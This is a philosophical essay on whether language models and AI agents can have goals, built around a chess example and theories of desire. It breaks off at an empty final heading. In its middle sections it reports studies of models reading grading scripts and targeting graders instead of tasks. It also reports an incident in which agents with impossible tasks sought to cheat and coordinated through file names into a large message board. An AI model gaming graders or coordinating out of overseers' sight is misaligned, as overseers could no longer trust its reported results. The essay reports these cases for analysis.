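# Can a Language Model Want to Win? Goals, Play and Understanding in Systems That Predict Text

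## How a language model produces text

A language model is a large neural network that takes in text and gives a probability to each thing that could come next. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on language models. People who use them soon start to say that the chatbot "wants to win" a game of chess or "is trying to finish" a piece of work. The usual objection is that a language model only predicts how a text continues, and that something that only predicts has no goals. Philosophers and AI researchers disagree about this inference, known as the argument from prediction, and part of their disagreement depends on facts about how the models work.

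### Tokens and probabilities

Language models read and write in tokens. A token is a word or a piece of a word ("ing", say), or a punctuation mark. Each model has a fixed list of them, and for OpenAI's *gpt-oss*, a pair of models that anyone can download, the list has 201,088 entries. Given the tokens so far, the network computes one number for every entry. The numbers add up to 1, and each is the probability that this token comes next:

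P(next token | tokens so far)

The upright bar means "given". The network turns input into output through many layers of arithmetic. Billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, determine what that arithmetic does. In each layer, the network also blends information from some tokens into its record of others, an operation called attention. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) gives the example "The student chose the class because it was easy", where attention lets the network connect "it" with "class".

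The network only produces the list of probabilities. A small separate program picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the network again on the longer text. This cycle, which *On the Semantics of Large Language Models* (2025) also describes, repeats until the answer is complete.

### A chess game as text

Chess players record their games in writing, so a model can meet chess as just another kind of text. Here is the start of a very short game:

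1. e4 e5 2. Qh5 Nc6 3. Bc4 Nf6

Each number introduces a move by White and then one by Black. Capital letters stand for pieces (Q for queen, B for bishop, N for knight), and the rest gives the square the piece moves to. A move without a capital is a pawn move. White's queen and bishop both attack f7, a square next to Black's king. Black's last move attacks the queen but leaves only the king defending f7. White can therefore play Qxf7 (queen takes on f7), which is checkmate. This trap works on beginners, but anyone who has seen it once can avoid it.

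Suppose a model is given this transcript and assigns Qxf7 a probability of 0.8, with the other 0.2 spread over everything else White might do. (The chess probabilities here and below are invented for illustration.) The move may well take several tokens. Its probability is then the product of each token's probability given the tokens before it, a rule that *Lecture Notes on Statistical Physics and Neural Networks* (2026) gives for any string. If "Q" has a probability of 0.85, "x" has 0.97 after "Q", and "f7" has 0.97 after "Qx", the product is about 0.80.

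Whether the mate appears on the screen also depends on the program that picks the tokens. With the same network, the mate appears in about four runs out of five if the program samples, drawing tokens at random in proportion to their probabilities, and every time if it always takes the most likely token.

### Pretraining

The weights start out random, and the first probabilities are worthless. In pretraining, engineers run the network over an enormous body of text (trillions of tokens, in OpenAI's case) and at each position compare its probabilities with the token that in fact came next. The measure of error is the loss:

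loss = −ln P(the token that came next)

Here ln is the natural logarithm. If White played Qxf7 and the model gave that move a probability of 0.8, the loss is 0.22. If White played a move to which the model gave a probability of 0.01, the loss is 4.6. A training algorithm then shifts the weights slightly in the direction that would have reduced the loss, and repeats this on more text.

This procedure favours probabilities that match the frequencies in the text. Suppose White finds the mate in 80% of the recorded games that reach this position, and treat all other moves as a single alternative. A model that gives the mate a probability of 0.8 has an average loss of 0.50, the lowest possible. A model that gives it 0.99, which is closer to how a good player would choose, has an average loss of 0.93. The strength of a move matters only so far as the people who played the games were strong.

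Game records often open with a header that gives the players' names, the result and their Elo ratings, the standard measure of playing strength. If the header names two beginners, a good predictor should lower its probability for Qxf7, perhaps to 0.6, because beginners overlook mates. If it names two masters, the probability should be closer to 0.98. The header matters even more one move earlier. Beginners often play the losing blunder 3...Nf6 here, while masters almost never do, so the better the model predicts, the more probability it gives to that blunder when the header names beginners. Models differ in how well they pick this up. Zhang, Jacob and colleagues (2024), in *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search*, put both players' ratings before the moves so that their model would play at a chosen human level, while the base model in *ChessGPT* (2023) scored about the same whatever rating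 it received.

A model fresh from pretraining, called a base model, is awkward to talk to. In *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"* (The Argument, 2026), the journalist Kelsey Piper reports typing "who was the president in 1880" into the base version of GPT-2, an early and weak OpenAI model. The model continued the sentence with an invented president who was the first "to resign under fire". A base model tends not to give a bare answer to a fragment like this because such an answer seldom follows one in ordinary text.

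### Post-training

Developers turn a base model into an assistant by training it further. In the simplest method, imitation, they collect or write examples of requests with good responses and train the model on them, using the same loss as before.

The other methods use reinforcement learning, in which the model produces its own outputs and training makes the rewarded ones more probable. For qualities that no program can measure, such as helpfulness, the reward comes from human ratings. People compare pairs of responses, and developers train a second network, the reward model, to give the preferred response the higher score. The reward model then scores thousands of new responses. When a program can check success, it can assign the reward without human raters, for example by testing whether code runs, whether a sum is right or whether a chess game ended in a win.

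A comparison of two chess systems illustrates the change of task. Stephen Downes, who writes about education and technology, relayed it from Garrin McGoldrick in September 2026. One system learns from grandmasters' games and outputs the move a grandmaster would most likely play. The other learns partly from games it generated itself and outputs the move with the best chance of winning. McGoldrick finds it strange to call the second a "next-move predictor", though both take in a position and output a move.

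For language models the usual objective has two parts:

maximise: average reward − β × (drift from the earlier model)

The drift, technically called the KL divergence, is the average of ln(new probability / old probability) over the new model's own outputs. The number β sets how much it counts. Developers include it because reward models have errors. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that a model which maximises the learned score alone may exploit those errors, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) says the likely result is a collapse onto a few narrow responses that score well for bad reasons.

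The best solution to this trade-off makes each output's new probability proportional to its old probability times exp(reward/β), so training shifts probability towards outputs that score well. If the reward is 1 for mating at once and 0 for any other move, and β is 0.25, the factor for the mate is exp(4), about 55, and the mate's probability rises from 0.8 to 0.995. Under the beginners' header it rises from 0.6 to 0.988, so the difference the header makes shrinks from 0.2 to less than 0.01.

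These numbers are no longer estimates of how beginners play, and they predict real beginners' games much less accurately than the old ones did. If 60% of beginners find the mate, the average loss rises from 0.67 to 1.77.

Li, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting vs. Acting*, found the same effect in real models. They compared base models from two families, Llama 2 and OLMo, with versions trained further by reinforcement learning from human ratings, and measured how well each predicted nine collections of existing text. The post-trained versions did consistently worse, even on conversations with chat assistants, the kind of text they were meant to produce. Extra training on the test collections did not close the gap. On text they had generated themselves, however, the post-trained models gave the top token an average probability of nearly 0.9, compared with well below 0.7 for the base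 models. These are old models, and developers now do far more reinforcement learning, so the finding is better evidence for the direction of the change than for its present size.

The AI researcher Murray Shanahan (2022) argues in *Talking About Large Language Models* that a model after reinforcement learning is still a model of how tokens are distributed in human language, only slightly skewed. On this account, it predicts which words, among those that users and raters would approve of, are most likely to come next. Shanahan suggests that adding enough approved text to the pretraining data could produce the same model. That may be true, but it is a weak result, because any set of probabilities is a correct forecast of some imaginary collection of text, namely the one you would get by sampling from it. Unlike pretraining, reinforcement learning has no existing collection of text against which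 anyone could check the forecast.

### From model to agent

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, so that its output has effects beyond text on a screen and those effects come back to it as text. OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (2026) describes this loop in Codex, the company's programming agent. An ordinary program around the model assembles the context, queries the model, executes tools and repeats these steps until the task is done, as summarized in *The Codex CLI Agent Loop Explained* (2026).

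In a chess version, the context might contain an instruction to play White on a website, a description of a tool that submits moves, and the transcript above. The model outputs tokens that amount to a request to submit Qxf7. The surrounding program detects the request and sends the move to the site, which returns a message that the game is over and White has won. The program adds that message to the context, and the model's next tokens depend on it. If the site had instead returned a connection error, the next tokens might have been a request to try again.

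Piper's article describes using Claude, Anthropic's model, to modify a video game. Piper told it that the game had crashed and that a screenshot of the error was on the desktop. The agent found the most recent screenshot, read the message, identified the fault and changed the code, and the game then ran. At every step, the model produced only a probability for each possible next token. Shanahan insists on distinguishing the bare model from the system that contains it, because only the system can check its words against something outside the text.

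### Four things called "prediction"

When people say that a language model "just predicts the next token", they may have any of four things in mind.

People who say that a language model does next-token prediction may mean its training task. *Next Token Prediction is a Misleading Term* (2026) keeps the phrase for this sense, as a name for pretraining, the first step in making a model. The phrase then describes a model's history, but only part of it if the model has since learned from winning games and passing tests.

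They may mean the form of the output. One reader replied to Piper that "All LLMs in all stages of production are next token predictors", which is correct about the form, since base models, assistants and agents all output a probability for each possible next token. But we learn little from the form, because AlphaZero, a DeepMind chess program that learned by playing against itself, also outputs probabilities for the next move, and those were never a forecast of what a person would write.

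A third possibility is the inner computation, the work the network does to get from the text to the probabilities. A network might give Qxf7 a probability of 0.8 by retrieving a famous sequence of moves, or by tracking where the pieces stand and registering that the king has no escape. The probability alone does not show which it did. Millière and Buckner call the step from "pretraining minimises prediction error" to "all the model does is predict tokens" the "redescription fallacy", because a learning objective does not fully describe what the resulting system does. The blogger Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* (2026), cites a study in which Anthropic researchers examined how Claude predicts where a line of text will break. They found that the network represents quantities such as the position in the line as points on a spiral curve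 in six dimensions, and compares them by rotating one curve against another. Although the task was literally next-token prediction, nobody could have inferred this method from the task alone.

Finally, prediction may be an aim, something a system acts to achieve. This claim is much stronger than the others, and none of them implies it. An agent playing White that aimed to predict accurately would have a reason to head for positions in which Black has only one legal reply, even if those positions were bad for White.

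## Does predicting text rule out having goals?

Critics who say that a chatbot cannot want to win, because it only predicts text, rarely spell out the steps in between. The argument from prediction needs three premises:

1. Developers train a language model to do one thing, which is to predict the next token.
2. A trained system does only what its developers trained it to do.
3. A system that only predicts has no goals.

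If all three premises are true, a language model has no goals, and a model that outputs Qxf7 in the game above is not trying to win. The conclusion follows from the premises, so the dispute is about whether they are true.

### Shanahan's version and Sutton's

The best support for premise 2 comes from Shanahan. If we give a model the words "The first person to walk on the Moon was" and it returns "Neil Armstrong", then according to Shanahan we have really asked which words are most likely to follow, given the statistics of public text, rather than asked about the Moon. "Twinkle twinkle" gets "little star" in the same way, though there is hardly any fact to know. In the chess case, we have asked the model what White is likely to play, not how White can win.

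Shanahan's claim was about knowledge and belief, and it covered only the bare model, without tools or the program that samples from it. Some readers took it more broadly, so Shanahan (2024), in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, rejected the view that ChatGPT is "just" a next-token predictor and therefore cannot have beliefs. For Shanahan, the word "belief" applies most naturally to creatures that find things out and change what they do, like a person who walks over to a pot to see whether there is water in it. The bare model is "completely passive", which makes it too different from such creatures for the word to be appropriate. A chatbot is somewhat more like them, and a system that can run code or move a robot is more like them still. Critics who cite Shanahan against a chess-playing agent are therefore attributing to him a view he does not hold.

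Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning and a winner of the Turing Award, supports premise 3. In the September 2025 interview *Richard Sutton*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel suggested that language models have a goal, which is next-token prediction. Sutton replied that this is not a goal because it doesn't change anything outside the model: "Tokens come at you, and if you predict them, you don't influence them." For Sutton, a goal is what makes one action better than another, and a system that only predicts accurately has no goal in this sense.

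This is right about pretraining. The games in the training data had already ended and no output of the model could alter them, so pretraining cannot have favoured outputs for their effect on the game. But when a model writes, each token it produces becomes part of the text it reads at the next step, so a model that writes out a whole game influences most of what it later reads. Sutton said something close to this a moment earlier in the interview, when he described the next token as the model's action and not as the world's response to it.

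That does not give the model a goal either. A river shapes the bed it will later run through, and nobody thinks the river has a goal. But it does mean that Sutton's reason applies only to training, so a critic needs another reason to deny that a model in use has goals.

### What training favours and what a system aims at

Evolution is the standard counterexample to premise 2. Natural selection favoured humans who passed on their genes, but people use contraception, and a few devote their lives to chess. If you knew only what selection favoured, you would have a poor idea of what any particular person wants.

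The AI researcher Alex Turner applied this to machines in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022). Turner imagines someone training a robot by pressing a button each time it puts trash in a can. Each press strengthens the computations that led to it, which were about trash and cans. The robot will therefore probably want to put trash away rather than want someone to press the button. To tell the two apart, you would have to offer the robot a choice between reward without the task and the task without reward. Turner calls a system a "reward optimizer" only if it reliably takes the reward.

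Ordinary training seldom offers that choice. If the robot earns reward only by reaching a certain object, and that object is the only red thing in the room, training favours reaching red things just as strongly as reaching that object. Several aims would have earned the same reward, and Turner adds that something similar is true of loss. We can therefore infer from a low loss that a model predicts well, but not whether it aims to predict, aims at something else or has no aim.

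This counts against premise 2, but it also counts against the views of some people who reject the argument. Patel suggests that the model's goal is next-token prediction, which means inferring the goal from the training task, and evolution shows that this inference is unreliable. The common remark that a model trained by reinforcement learning "wants reward" relies on the same inference.

Turner also expected that trained systems would mostly not come to care about reward, but recent evidence casts some doubt on this. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) examined two saved versions of a model in the same line as OpenAI's reasoning model o3, using tasks designed to bring out reward-seeking. The models reasoned explicitly about the grader in 30–32% of transcripts, and in 39–42% their final action targeted the grader rather than the task. Some versions looked for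 the grading script and read it. *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* describes a model that increasingly followed hints about reward over direct instructions as reinforcement learning went on.

Turner acknowledged that the essay had not analysed reinforcement learning that starts from a pretrained language model, and the difference probably matters. A robot that has only handled trash has no thoughts about reward for training to strengthen, while a language model has been trained on a great deal of text about rewards and graders before reinforcement learning begins. Even so, these results do not show that the models value reward for its own sake. In a post about the same research, OpenAI points out that its definition of a reward-seeker also covers a model that pursues the grader's approval as a means to something else. Researchers also designed the tests to provoke the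 behaviour, so the percentages do not estimate how often it happens in ordinary use.

The sceptic can reply that animals had to act to survive, and desires are part of how they do so. Pretraining never required the model to act. Evolution shows that selection does not determine which goals a creature has, but this applies only to creatures that have goals, and a base model might have none. I think this reply is correct, but it depends on the model never having had to act, which is a different reason from the one in premise 2.

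### Two true descriptions of one process

Premise 2 can also rest on the claim that, whatever training did, the finished network only computes probabilities for tokens. Millière and Buckner named the mistake in this reasoning the redescription fallacy in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024). The fallacy is to argue that a system cannot have some mental capacity simply because a less abstract description also fits what it does. A piano is a set of hammers striking strings, and it still produces harmony. Similarly, saying that a person's neurons are firing does not rule out that she wants tea. The argument works only with evidence that a system fitting the less abstract description could never have the capacity, and "it only predicts tokens" supplies no such evidence.

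*Deflating Deflationism* (Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues, 2025) argues that explaining a language model's behaviour as text prediction makes explanations in terms of goals superfluous only if the two compete, so that accepting one means rejecting the other, and the prediction explanation is better. Most people do not think that brain science and psychology compete in this way. A critic who thinks that prediction and goals do compete as explanations of language models must either say the same about brain science and psychology in humans or explain why the two cases differ.

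The prediction story is certainly simpler, but it explains very little. "It predicted the next token" would be just as true if the model had retreated its queen to d1. "It is trying to win" rules out that retreat and also lets us predict what the model will do if the game changes. If Black had played a pawn to g6, blocking the queen's path to f7 and attacking the queen, a player who wants to win would probably move the queen to f3, threatening the same mate again. *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors* (Grzankowski, Downes and Forber, 2024) makes a similar point with two imaginary models, one trained on baseball and one on baking. Both predict tokens, so token prediction cannot explain why the first is good on the pitchers of the 1970s and hopeless on how to whisk an egg. The paper also asks why critics stop at tokens, when the network is, at a lower level, only doing arithmetic. Critics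 who think "it only does arithmetic" leaves something out already accept that a true description can be incomplete.

Still, two descriptions can be compatible without both being true. "The metal strip bends as the room cools" does not exclude "the thermostat wants the room to be warm", yet few people conclude that thermostats have wants. The g6 example is also weaker than it looks, because the queen's move to f3 is common in recorded games, so a good forecast of human play would also include it. To separate the two explanations, you would need positions where the winning move differs from the usual human move.

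Grzankowski and Keeling also concede that the explanations do sometimes compete. Models train on text full of people describing their experiences, which plausibly explains why a model would report experiences even if it had none. A chatbot's sentence "I really want to win this one" can seemingly be explained the same way, since chess players often write such things.

Shanahan's version of the argument is the hardest to dismiss as mere redescription, because it does not depend on the word "just". Shanahan allows that training may have produced unexpected mechanisms inside the network, but argues that none of them could amount to belief in the full sense, because the bare model cannot check its words against anything else. A parallel argument about goals would be that the bare model has no outcome outside the text to bring about. That is a serious point, but it no longer applies once someone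 connects the model to a chess website.

### Predicting a player who wants to win

Much of the text that models learn from comes from people who were trying to achieve something. Predicting what they wrote well may require working out how to achieve it. *Aren't AIs just predicting the next token?*, an online supplement to a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, gives the example of an interview in which a student asks a physics professor a question and the professor thinks in silence before answering. If the answer is new, a model can predict it accurately only by doing the physics that the professor did.

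Chess works the same way. Most games soon reach a position that nobody has recorded before. To predict a master's moves from there, a model has to work out which moves are good, because it has no earlier game to copy.

Sutton disagrees. He told Patel that people have a model of the world, and that mimicking people is not the same as having one. He argued that a language model can predict what a person would say, but not what will happen. In chess the two are closely linked, because the moves a master writes down depend on what would happen after each possible reply, and the record usually ends with the result.

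*Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (2025) gives a reason to think that training on single tokens could produce something like a plan, which has to stay consistent over many moves. It proves that if some program can tell a model's longer continuations from real text, then the model's next-token loss can be reduced.

A simplified case with invented numbers shows why. Suppose a program checks whether a player who starts an attack goes on to follow it up. Of the real games, 90% pass the check, but only 60% of the model's games do. Now multiply the probability of every game that passes by 1.5, and of every game that fails by 0.25. The probabilities still add up to 1, because 0.6 × 1.5 + 0.4 × 0.25 = 1. The average loss on real games falls by

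0.9 × ln 1.5 + 0.1 × ln 0.25 ≈ 0.23

The loss on a whole game is the sum of the losses on its tokens, so if the loss on the game falls, the next-token predictions have improved overall. A model that does not keep track of its earlier attacks has not yet minimised its loss, even though the loss is measured one token at a time.

So a good enough predictor has to compute what serves White's purpose, but this doesn't show that it has that purpose. A competent Black player also works out that Qxf7 is mate, in order to prevent it, and a commentator may work it out without caring who wins. A base model also predicts both sides. It computes what helps White, then what helps Black, and it produces blunders if the header names two beginners. If working out how to achieve a goal were enough to have that goal, the model would want both White and Black to win within the same few tokens. This is a strong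 reason not to attribute goals to a base model just because it can play well.

Predicting text is a weaker reason to deny that a model has goals when the model's output becomes the move. If someone in another room plays a commentator's recommendations on a real board, the commentator now steers the game, although nothing about the commentator has changed. An agent that submits a master's likely move to a chess website is in much the same position. Whether such steering counts as wanting depends on what wanting is. Whether the want would belong to the network or to the player whose moves it produces is a further question.

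Yudkowsky and Soares's supplement goes further and argues that training for prediction alone would probably lead a model to steer the world eventually, since scientists often predict well by designing experiments. This argument doesn't fit well with pretraining, where a model's outputs don't affect the text it has to predict. The supplement also suggests, more plausibly, that a good predictor would have to steer its own attention to the parts of a problem that matter. But directing attention to the f7 square in a chess game is very different from wanting to win.

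### After reinforcement learning

Premise 1 was true of GPT-2 but is not true of the assistants and agents people use now. *Aren't AIs just predicting the next token?* illustrates the difference with a dirty joke. ChatGPT can probably predict that the joke ends on a swear word, but when it starts telling the joke, it often switches to another punchline because later training made it unlikely to swear.

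Grzankowski, Downes and Forber argue that training a language model to answer questions and give advice changes what it is for. Play-Doh began as a wallpaper cleaner, but it became a toy after children played with it and the manufacturer developed it for that use, adding colours and moulds. WD-40 was designed to displace water. Many people use it as a lubricant, but the company does not seem to have reworked the basic product for that purpose, so on this view it is still a water displacer. Language models resemble Play-Doh because developers went on to train them for a new use.

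The system around the model matters too. In *Six misconceptions about large language models*, Lin (2026) writes that next-token prediction inside a loop with tools can implement a policy, a rule that selects an action for each situation. Lin cites GeneGPT, which gives a language model access to genetics databases. It scored 0.83 on a genomics test, while models without such tools scored between 0.00 and 0.44.

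When Patel mentioned models that had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, even Sutton allowed that in mathematics they "can have a goal to find the proof". Sutton reasoned that mathematics is a matter of computation, while the consequences of acting in the physical world have to be learned from experience. But those models produce their proofs token by token, like any other text, so if they can have a goal, producing tokens does not prevent a system from having one.

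Sutton could instead argue that having a goal requires learning from surprises, and that language models are never really surprised because nothing that happens in use leads them to adjust. Their weights do stay fixed in use, but an agent that receives an error message can still try something else within the same task. It is also doubtful that having a goal requires lasting learning, since people with severe amnesia may form no new long-term memories and still want things, such as food.

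The sceptic's stronger argument is that the new training shows little about whether a model has goals. Something can have a function without wanting anything, as Play-Doh does. Lin stresses that a model can implement a policy, but denies that these systems have unified beliefs or intentions, and would reserve such words for carefully specified functional roles. Turner's robot is an even bigger problem for those who think a model trained to win wants to win. Rewarding a model for winning does not guarantee that it aims at winning, since it may have picked up habits that happened to win in the positions it trained on. Inferring that a model wants to win because it was trained to win is the same mistake as inferring that it only predicts because it was trained to predict.

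### What is left of the argument

The argument looks strongest for a bare model whose probabilities nobody uses, which very likely has no goals. But a printed table of the best moves in every chess endgame has no goals either, and it predicts nothing. The table and the bare model are alike in that neither acts.

Predicting text neither shows that a system has goals nor rules them out. People who disagree about whether a chess-playing agent wants to win therefore both need an account of what wanting is. Good moves and a history of rewards are not enough to show that the agent wants to win. Someone who denies that it does has to name something it lacks, such as a preference that persists when the prompt changes, or any feeling about the result.

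## What it means to want something

The word "want" first meant "lack" and then "need", as in "the motor wants a tune-up". *Anthropomorphize AI, but first learn what 'AI wants' means* (Cheung, 2026) dates the sense of desire only to the eighteenth century. People say that a cat scratching at the door "wants in" without first deciding what the cat feels. Likewise, someone who says that an AI agent wants to win may mean only that its actions are best explained as serving that aim, which is wanting in the behavioural sense. Wanting in the felt sense also requires an experienced urge or caring about the result.

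Philosophers have four main accounts of desire. All of them imply that a person who has entered a chess tournament normally wants to win. They differ on whether to attribute desires to a thermostat set to 20 °C, a chess engine (a program that searches through possible moves and scores the resulting positions), a base model that continues the transcript of a game, and an AI agent that plays on a website.

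### Dennett's chess computer

In the essay *Intentional Systems* (1971), the philosopher Daniel Dennett asked how someone playing against a chess computer could predict its next move. You could trace the currents through the circuits, which is hopeless in practice. You could study the program and work out what it will do if it runs as designed. Or you could assume that the computer wants to win and knows the rules and the position, and ask what a rational player would do. Dennett called this the intentional stance, and thought it the only practical method against a good program, because even the programmers cannot work through the code in time. In the position where White's queen can mate on f7, the stance yields Qxf7 within seconds for any competent program, whatever its code.

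The intentional stance is only a method of prediction. Interpretationism is the further claim that a system has beliefs and desires if and only if supposing that it does explains its behaviour well. On this view, "this model wants to win" is true if that want, together with suitable beliefs about the board, best explains the model's moves, with no further requirement about what happens inside the model.

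Critics object that this is far too generous, because a determined interpreter can find a desire in anything. A reader of Nate Soares's post *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting* pointed out that any sequence of behaviour maximises some function, such as one that gives a score of 1 to exactly that behaviour and 0 to everything else.

Dennett's answer, in the essay *True Believers* (1981), used the example of a lectern. A lectern behaves just as a rational agent would if it believed it stood at the centre of the civilised world and wanted above all to stay there. But ascribing that desire to the lectern doesn't help you predict what it will do, because you already knew it would stay put.

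Suppose a chess engine has 30 legal moves and you know only the rules. If you give each move a probability of 1/30, your loss (the measure of error used in pretraining) is ln 30, or about 3.4. If you assume that the engine wants to win, you may be able to narrow the choice to three good moves. If you give those three equal probability and the engine plays one of them, your loss is ln 3, or about 1.1. Over a game of 40 moves, such reductions add up to a large one. Assuming that the lectern has desires barely reduces your loss, because it was already close to zero. Some numerical measures of goal-directedness use this kind of comparison.

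The thermostat is closer to the lectern than to the engine, because "it wants the room at 20 °C" lets us predict hardly anything more than "it turns on the heating below 20 °C" does. Dennett was still willing to put thermostats at the bottom of a scale with people at the top, and he denied that there is a sharp line between them.

This reply seems to make wanting depend on who is watching. Someone with enough computing power could predict the engine from its code alone and would gain nothing from the intentional stance, but surely the engine would still want to win. In *Real Patterns* (1991), Dennett replied that a pattern is real if some description of it is shorter than a complete list of the details, whether or not anyone uses that description. Two engines may share no code and still both capture any queen left undefended. An observer could predict every capture from their code and still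 miss this shared pattern. I think Dennett's reply deals with the worry about observers. But because descriptions can be more or less efficient, an interpretationist has to accept that wanting comes in degrees.

A base model fails the test for a different reason from the lectern. Its moves give us plenty to predict, but we predict them badly if we assume that it wants to win, because it also blunders when the game's header names beginners. If we instead assume that it continues the game as players like those would, we can predict both the blunders and the strong moves. We could say that the model wants to continue the game accurately, but this adds as little as saying that the lectern wants to stay put.

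With an AI agent, the gain can be large. This kind of evidence changed the mind of the mathematician and Fields Medalist Timothy Gowers. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, Gowers (2026) recalls that his main argument in a January 2025 conversation with Eliezer Yudkowsky was that an AI could not want to kill everyone unless it had wants, which he doubted. He now considers his earlier arguments to be among the first that come to mind, and says specialists answered them long ago. Cheung quotes his definition of AI wants as "outward behaviour that it is reasonable to think of as fulfilling aims", where the aims result from training. Gowers explicitly excludes felt urges, and puts the probability that AI has wants in this sense at "basically 100%".

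Gowers pointed to an incident in July 2026, which Cheung summarises from an investigation by METR and Redwood Research. OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents on a cybersecurity test whose designers estimated that 30–40% of the tasks were impossible by mistake. Agents with impossible tasks kept looking for a way to cheat. One noticed that other agents used the same store of software packages, and asked them for help through the names of stored files. This grew into a message board with about 1,200 agents on it. You would hardly have expected a message board if you knew only that the agents produced likely text, but assuming that they were trying to get their tasks marked as solved would at least have led you to expect them to look for another route.

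Gowers's definition does not settle when it is "reasonable" to think of behaviour in this way, and Dennett's test of predictive gain is a good way to decide. Cheung instead argues that a model trained on a reward is built to get the reward and therefore wants it. That does not follow, as Turner's example of the trash-collecting robot showed. If wanting is defined by outward behaviour, you have to look at the behaviour to find out which aim the system has.

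### Steering towards a result

Dispositionalists say that to want something is to be disposed to bring it about. The standard formulation comes from the philosopher Robert Stalnaker, who defined desire and belief together in 1984. On his definition, you want a result if you are inclined to do what would probably produce it, supposing your beliefs were true.

The clause about beliefs matters because a player can want to win and still play badly. Suppose an agent has lost track of the game and represents Black's pawn as still on g7, when it has moved to g6 and blocks the queen's path. The agent submits Qxf7 and the website rejects the move as illegal. If the agent had been right about the pawn, the move would have won, so the attempt still fits a desire to win. But you can defend almost any claim about what an agent wants by changing the beliefs you attribute to it. An agent that retreats its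 queen for no reason might want to lose, or it might want to win and overrate the retreat. Telling these apart requires seeing how the agent acts in many different situations.

Dispositionalism and interpretationism both attribute wants on the basis of conduct. But dispositionalism also counts what a system would do in situations that never arise, whether or not anyone needs to explain it. On this view, "This model wants to win" is true if the model would keep doing what it believes is needed to win across a wide range of changes, such as an unfamiliar opening, a stronger opponent or a lost connection.

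The difficult part is deciding how wide the range must be. If someone opens a window, the thermostat runs the heating for longer. If someone puts ice on the sensor, the thermostat heats a room that is already warm, but Stalnaker's definition treats this as a false belief, not a missing desire. The thermostat really fails when someone cuts the cable to the boiler, because it has no other way to warm the room. A person who wants to be warm can light a fire or put on a coat instead.

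In *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things in the behaviorist sense*, Soares argues that a system cannot do well at long tasks without this sort of persistence. When he wrote the post, language models were poor at large engineering projects and also showed little that looked like desire, and he claimed that these were more or less the same fact. He argues that the more a system's success depends on making and revising long-term plans, the more consistently it will steer things into particular states.

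Nobody can write out a complete plan for a long task in advance. If a task has 50 steps and each can turn out in three ways, a complete plan would need instructions for 3⁵⁰ possible sequences of outcomes, or about 7 × 10²³. Whatever carries out the task therefore has to keep checking what has happened and choosing the next step towards the same target. Soares says that a system that keeps redirecting itself towards its target despite obstacles wants things "in the behaviorist sense". He thinks that training a system to achieve one thing may make it want something else.

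One of two good objections in the discussion under the post is about chess. Soares had offered chess as a small example: a program that wins however you reply is steering the board towards checkmate. A commenter answered that the program will do nothing to stop you if you flip the board over or refuse to move its pieces. Either the program wants to win, in which case we can't infer anything about what a system will do in the real world from the fact that it wants something, or it doesn't, in which case long-term planning is possible without wanting.

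The best response is to accept that a chess engine wants to win and say how far the want extends. The engine steers chess positions towards mate better than any person, but it does not steer anything else. If someone flips the board in a tournament, a human player protests to the arbiter, because a human wants to win the event and not only to reach a certain position. Saying that the engine wants to win misleads people only if they forget that the want is limited to positions on the board.

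The other objection is that you can change what a system wants just by changing the prompt, if wanting something means only that the system, when asked to get it, proposes good strategies and adapts them to obstacles. A system that can suggest the best move for White may do the same for Black just as well. This looks like skill at finding means to any end, which is different from having an end. Another commenter replied that it depends on what you count as part of the system. The model on its own may have no goal, but the model together with a program that keeps asking it for the next step towards a win does steer towards winning.

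This fits the chess agent well. The instruction to win stays in the context from move to move, and the system as a whole pursues the win. Soares's argument therefore supports the claim that a *system* that succeeds at long tasks has wants in the behavioural sense, but it gives much less support to the claim that the network would pursue the same goal under another prompt. Many people worried about AI have the second claim in mind.

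### States inside the system

For representationalists such as Jerry Fodor and Fred Dretske, a desire to win would be an inner state that represents winning and, together with beliefs about the position, causes moves that lead to a win. Functionalists define a mental state by its causal role, meaning what causes it and what it causes in combination with other states. It doesn't matter on either view whether the state is in brain tissue or silicon.

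A remark about a chess program shows how representationalism differs from interpretationism. Dennett quoted a programmer who said of a rival's program, "it thinks it should get its queen out early". The remark was useful to anyone playing against the program, but no line of its code contained such a rule, and the early queen moves resulted from other rules working together. An interpretationist can count the remark as literally true, while a representationalist has to find a state with that content or treat the remark as a figure of speech.

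The chess engine fits this account of wanting to win quite well. It scores positions, with a forced mate at the top, and its search selects the move that leads to the best score. The thermostat is a more doubtful case because its dial setting cannot combine with different beliefs to produce different plans. The setting does stand for a temperature and cause heating, which may satisfy a very lenient functionalist.

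The most detailed examination for language models is *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* by the philosophers Simon Goldstein and Benjamin Levinstein (2026). They argue that language models meet five conditions that theories of representation impose. A representing state should carry information about the world, affect behaviour, support sensible reasoning, match the structure of what it represents, and have emerged from some process of selection.

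Their main example is a small model trained on move lists from the board game Othello, without the rules or a picture of the board. Researchers trained separate programs, called probes, to read the state of each of the 64 squares (black, white or empty) from the model's internal activity, and the probes were wrong only 1.7% of the time. A version trained on games that began with only three of the four possible opening moves played just as well after the fourth, so the model had not simply memorised games.

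This is good evidence for something like a belief about the board, but it doesn't show a desire. A commentator and a player can have the same picture of the position, but the player also has a state that favours one result. To find such a state in a language model, researchers would need something they could switch from "White wins" to "White loses", so that the moves changed from good to bad while the model's record of the position stayed accurate. This is especially hard with a base model, because it may well represent White's desire to win without sharing it.

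Cappelen and Dever (2025) argue in *Going Whole Hog*, a book-length defence of the view that ChatGPT has a mind, that finding a state inside a model with current research methods is neither necessary nor sufficient for there to be a mental state. When a researcher calls part of a network a "dog snout detector", the label comes from the researcher. If a pattern of neurons in the shape of Argentina lit up whenever you thought about Aristotle, it would not follow that you were thinking about Argentina. This is a fair warning about labels, but it has less force against the switching experiment, which would test what a state does rather than what it looks like.

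### Feeling and caring

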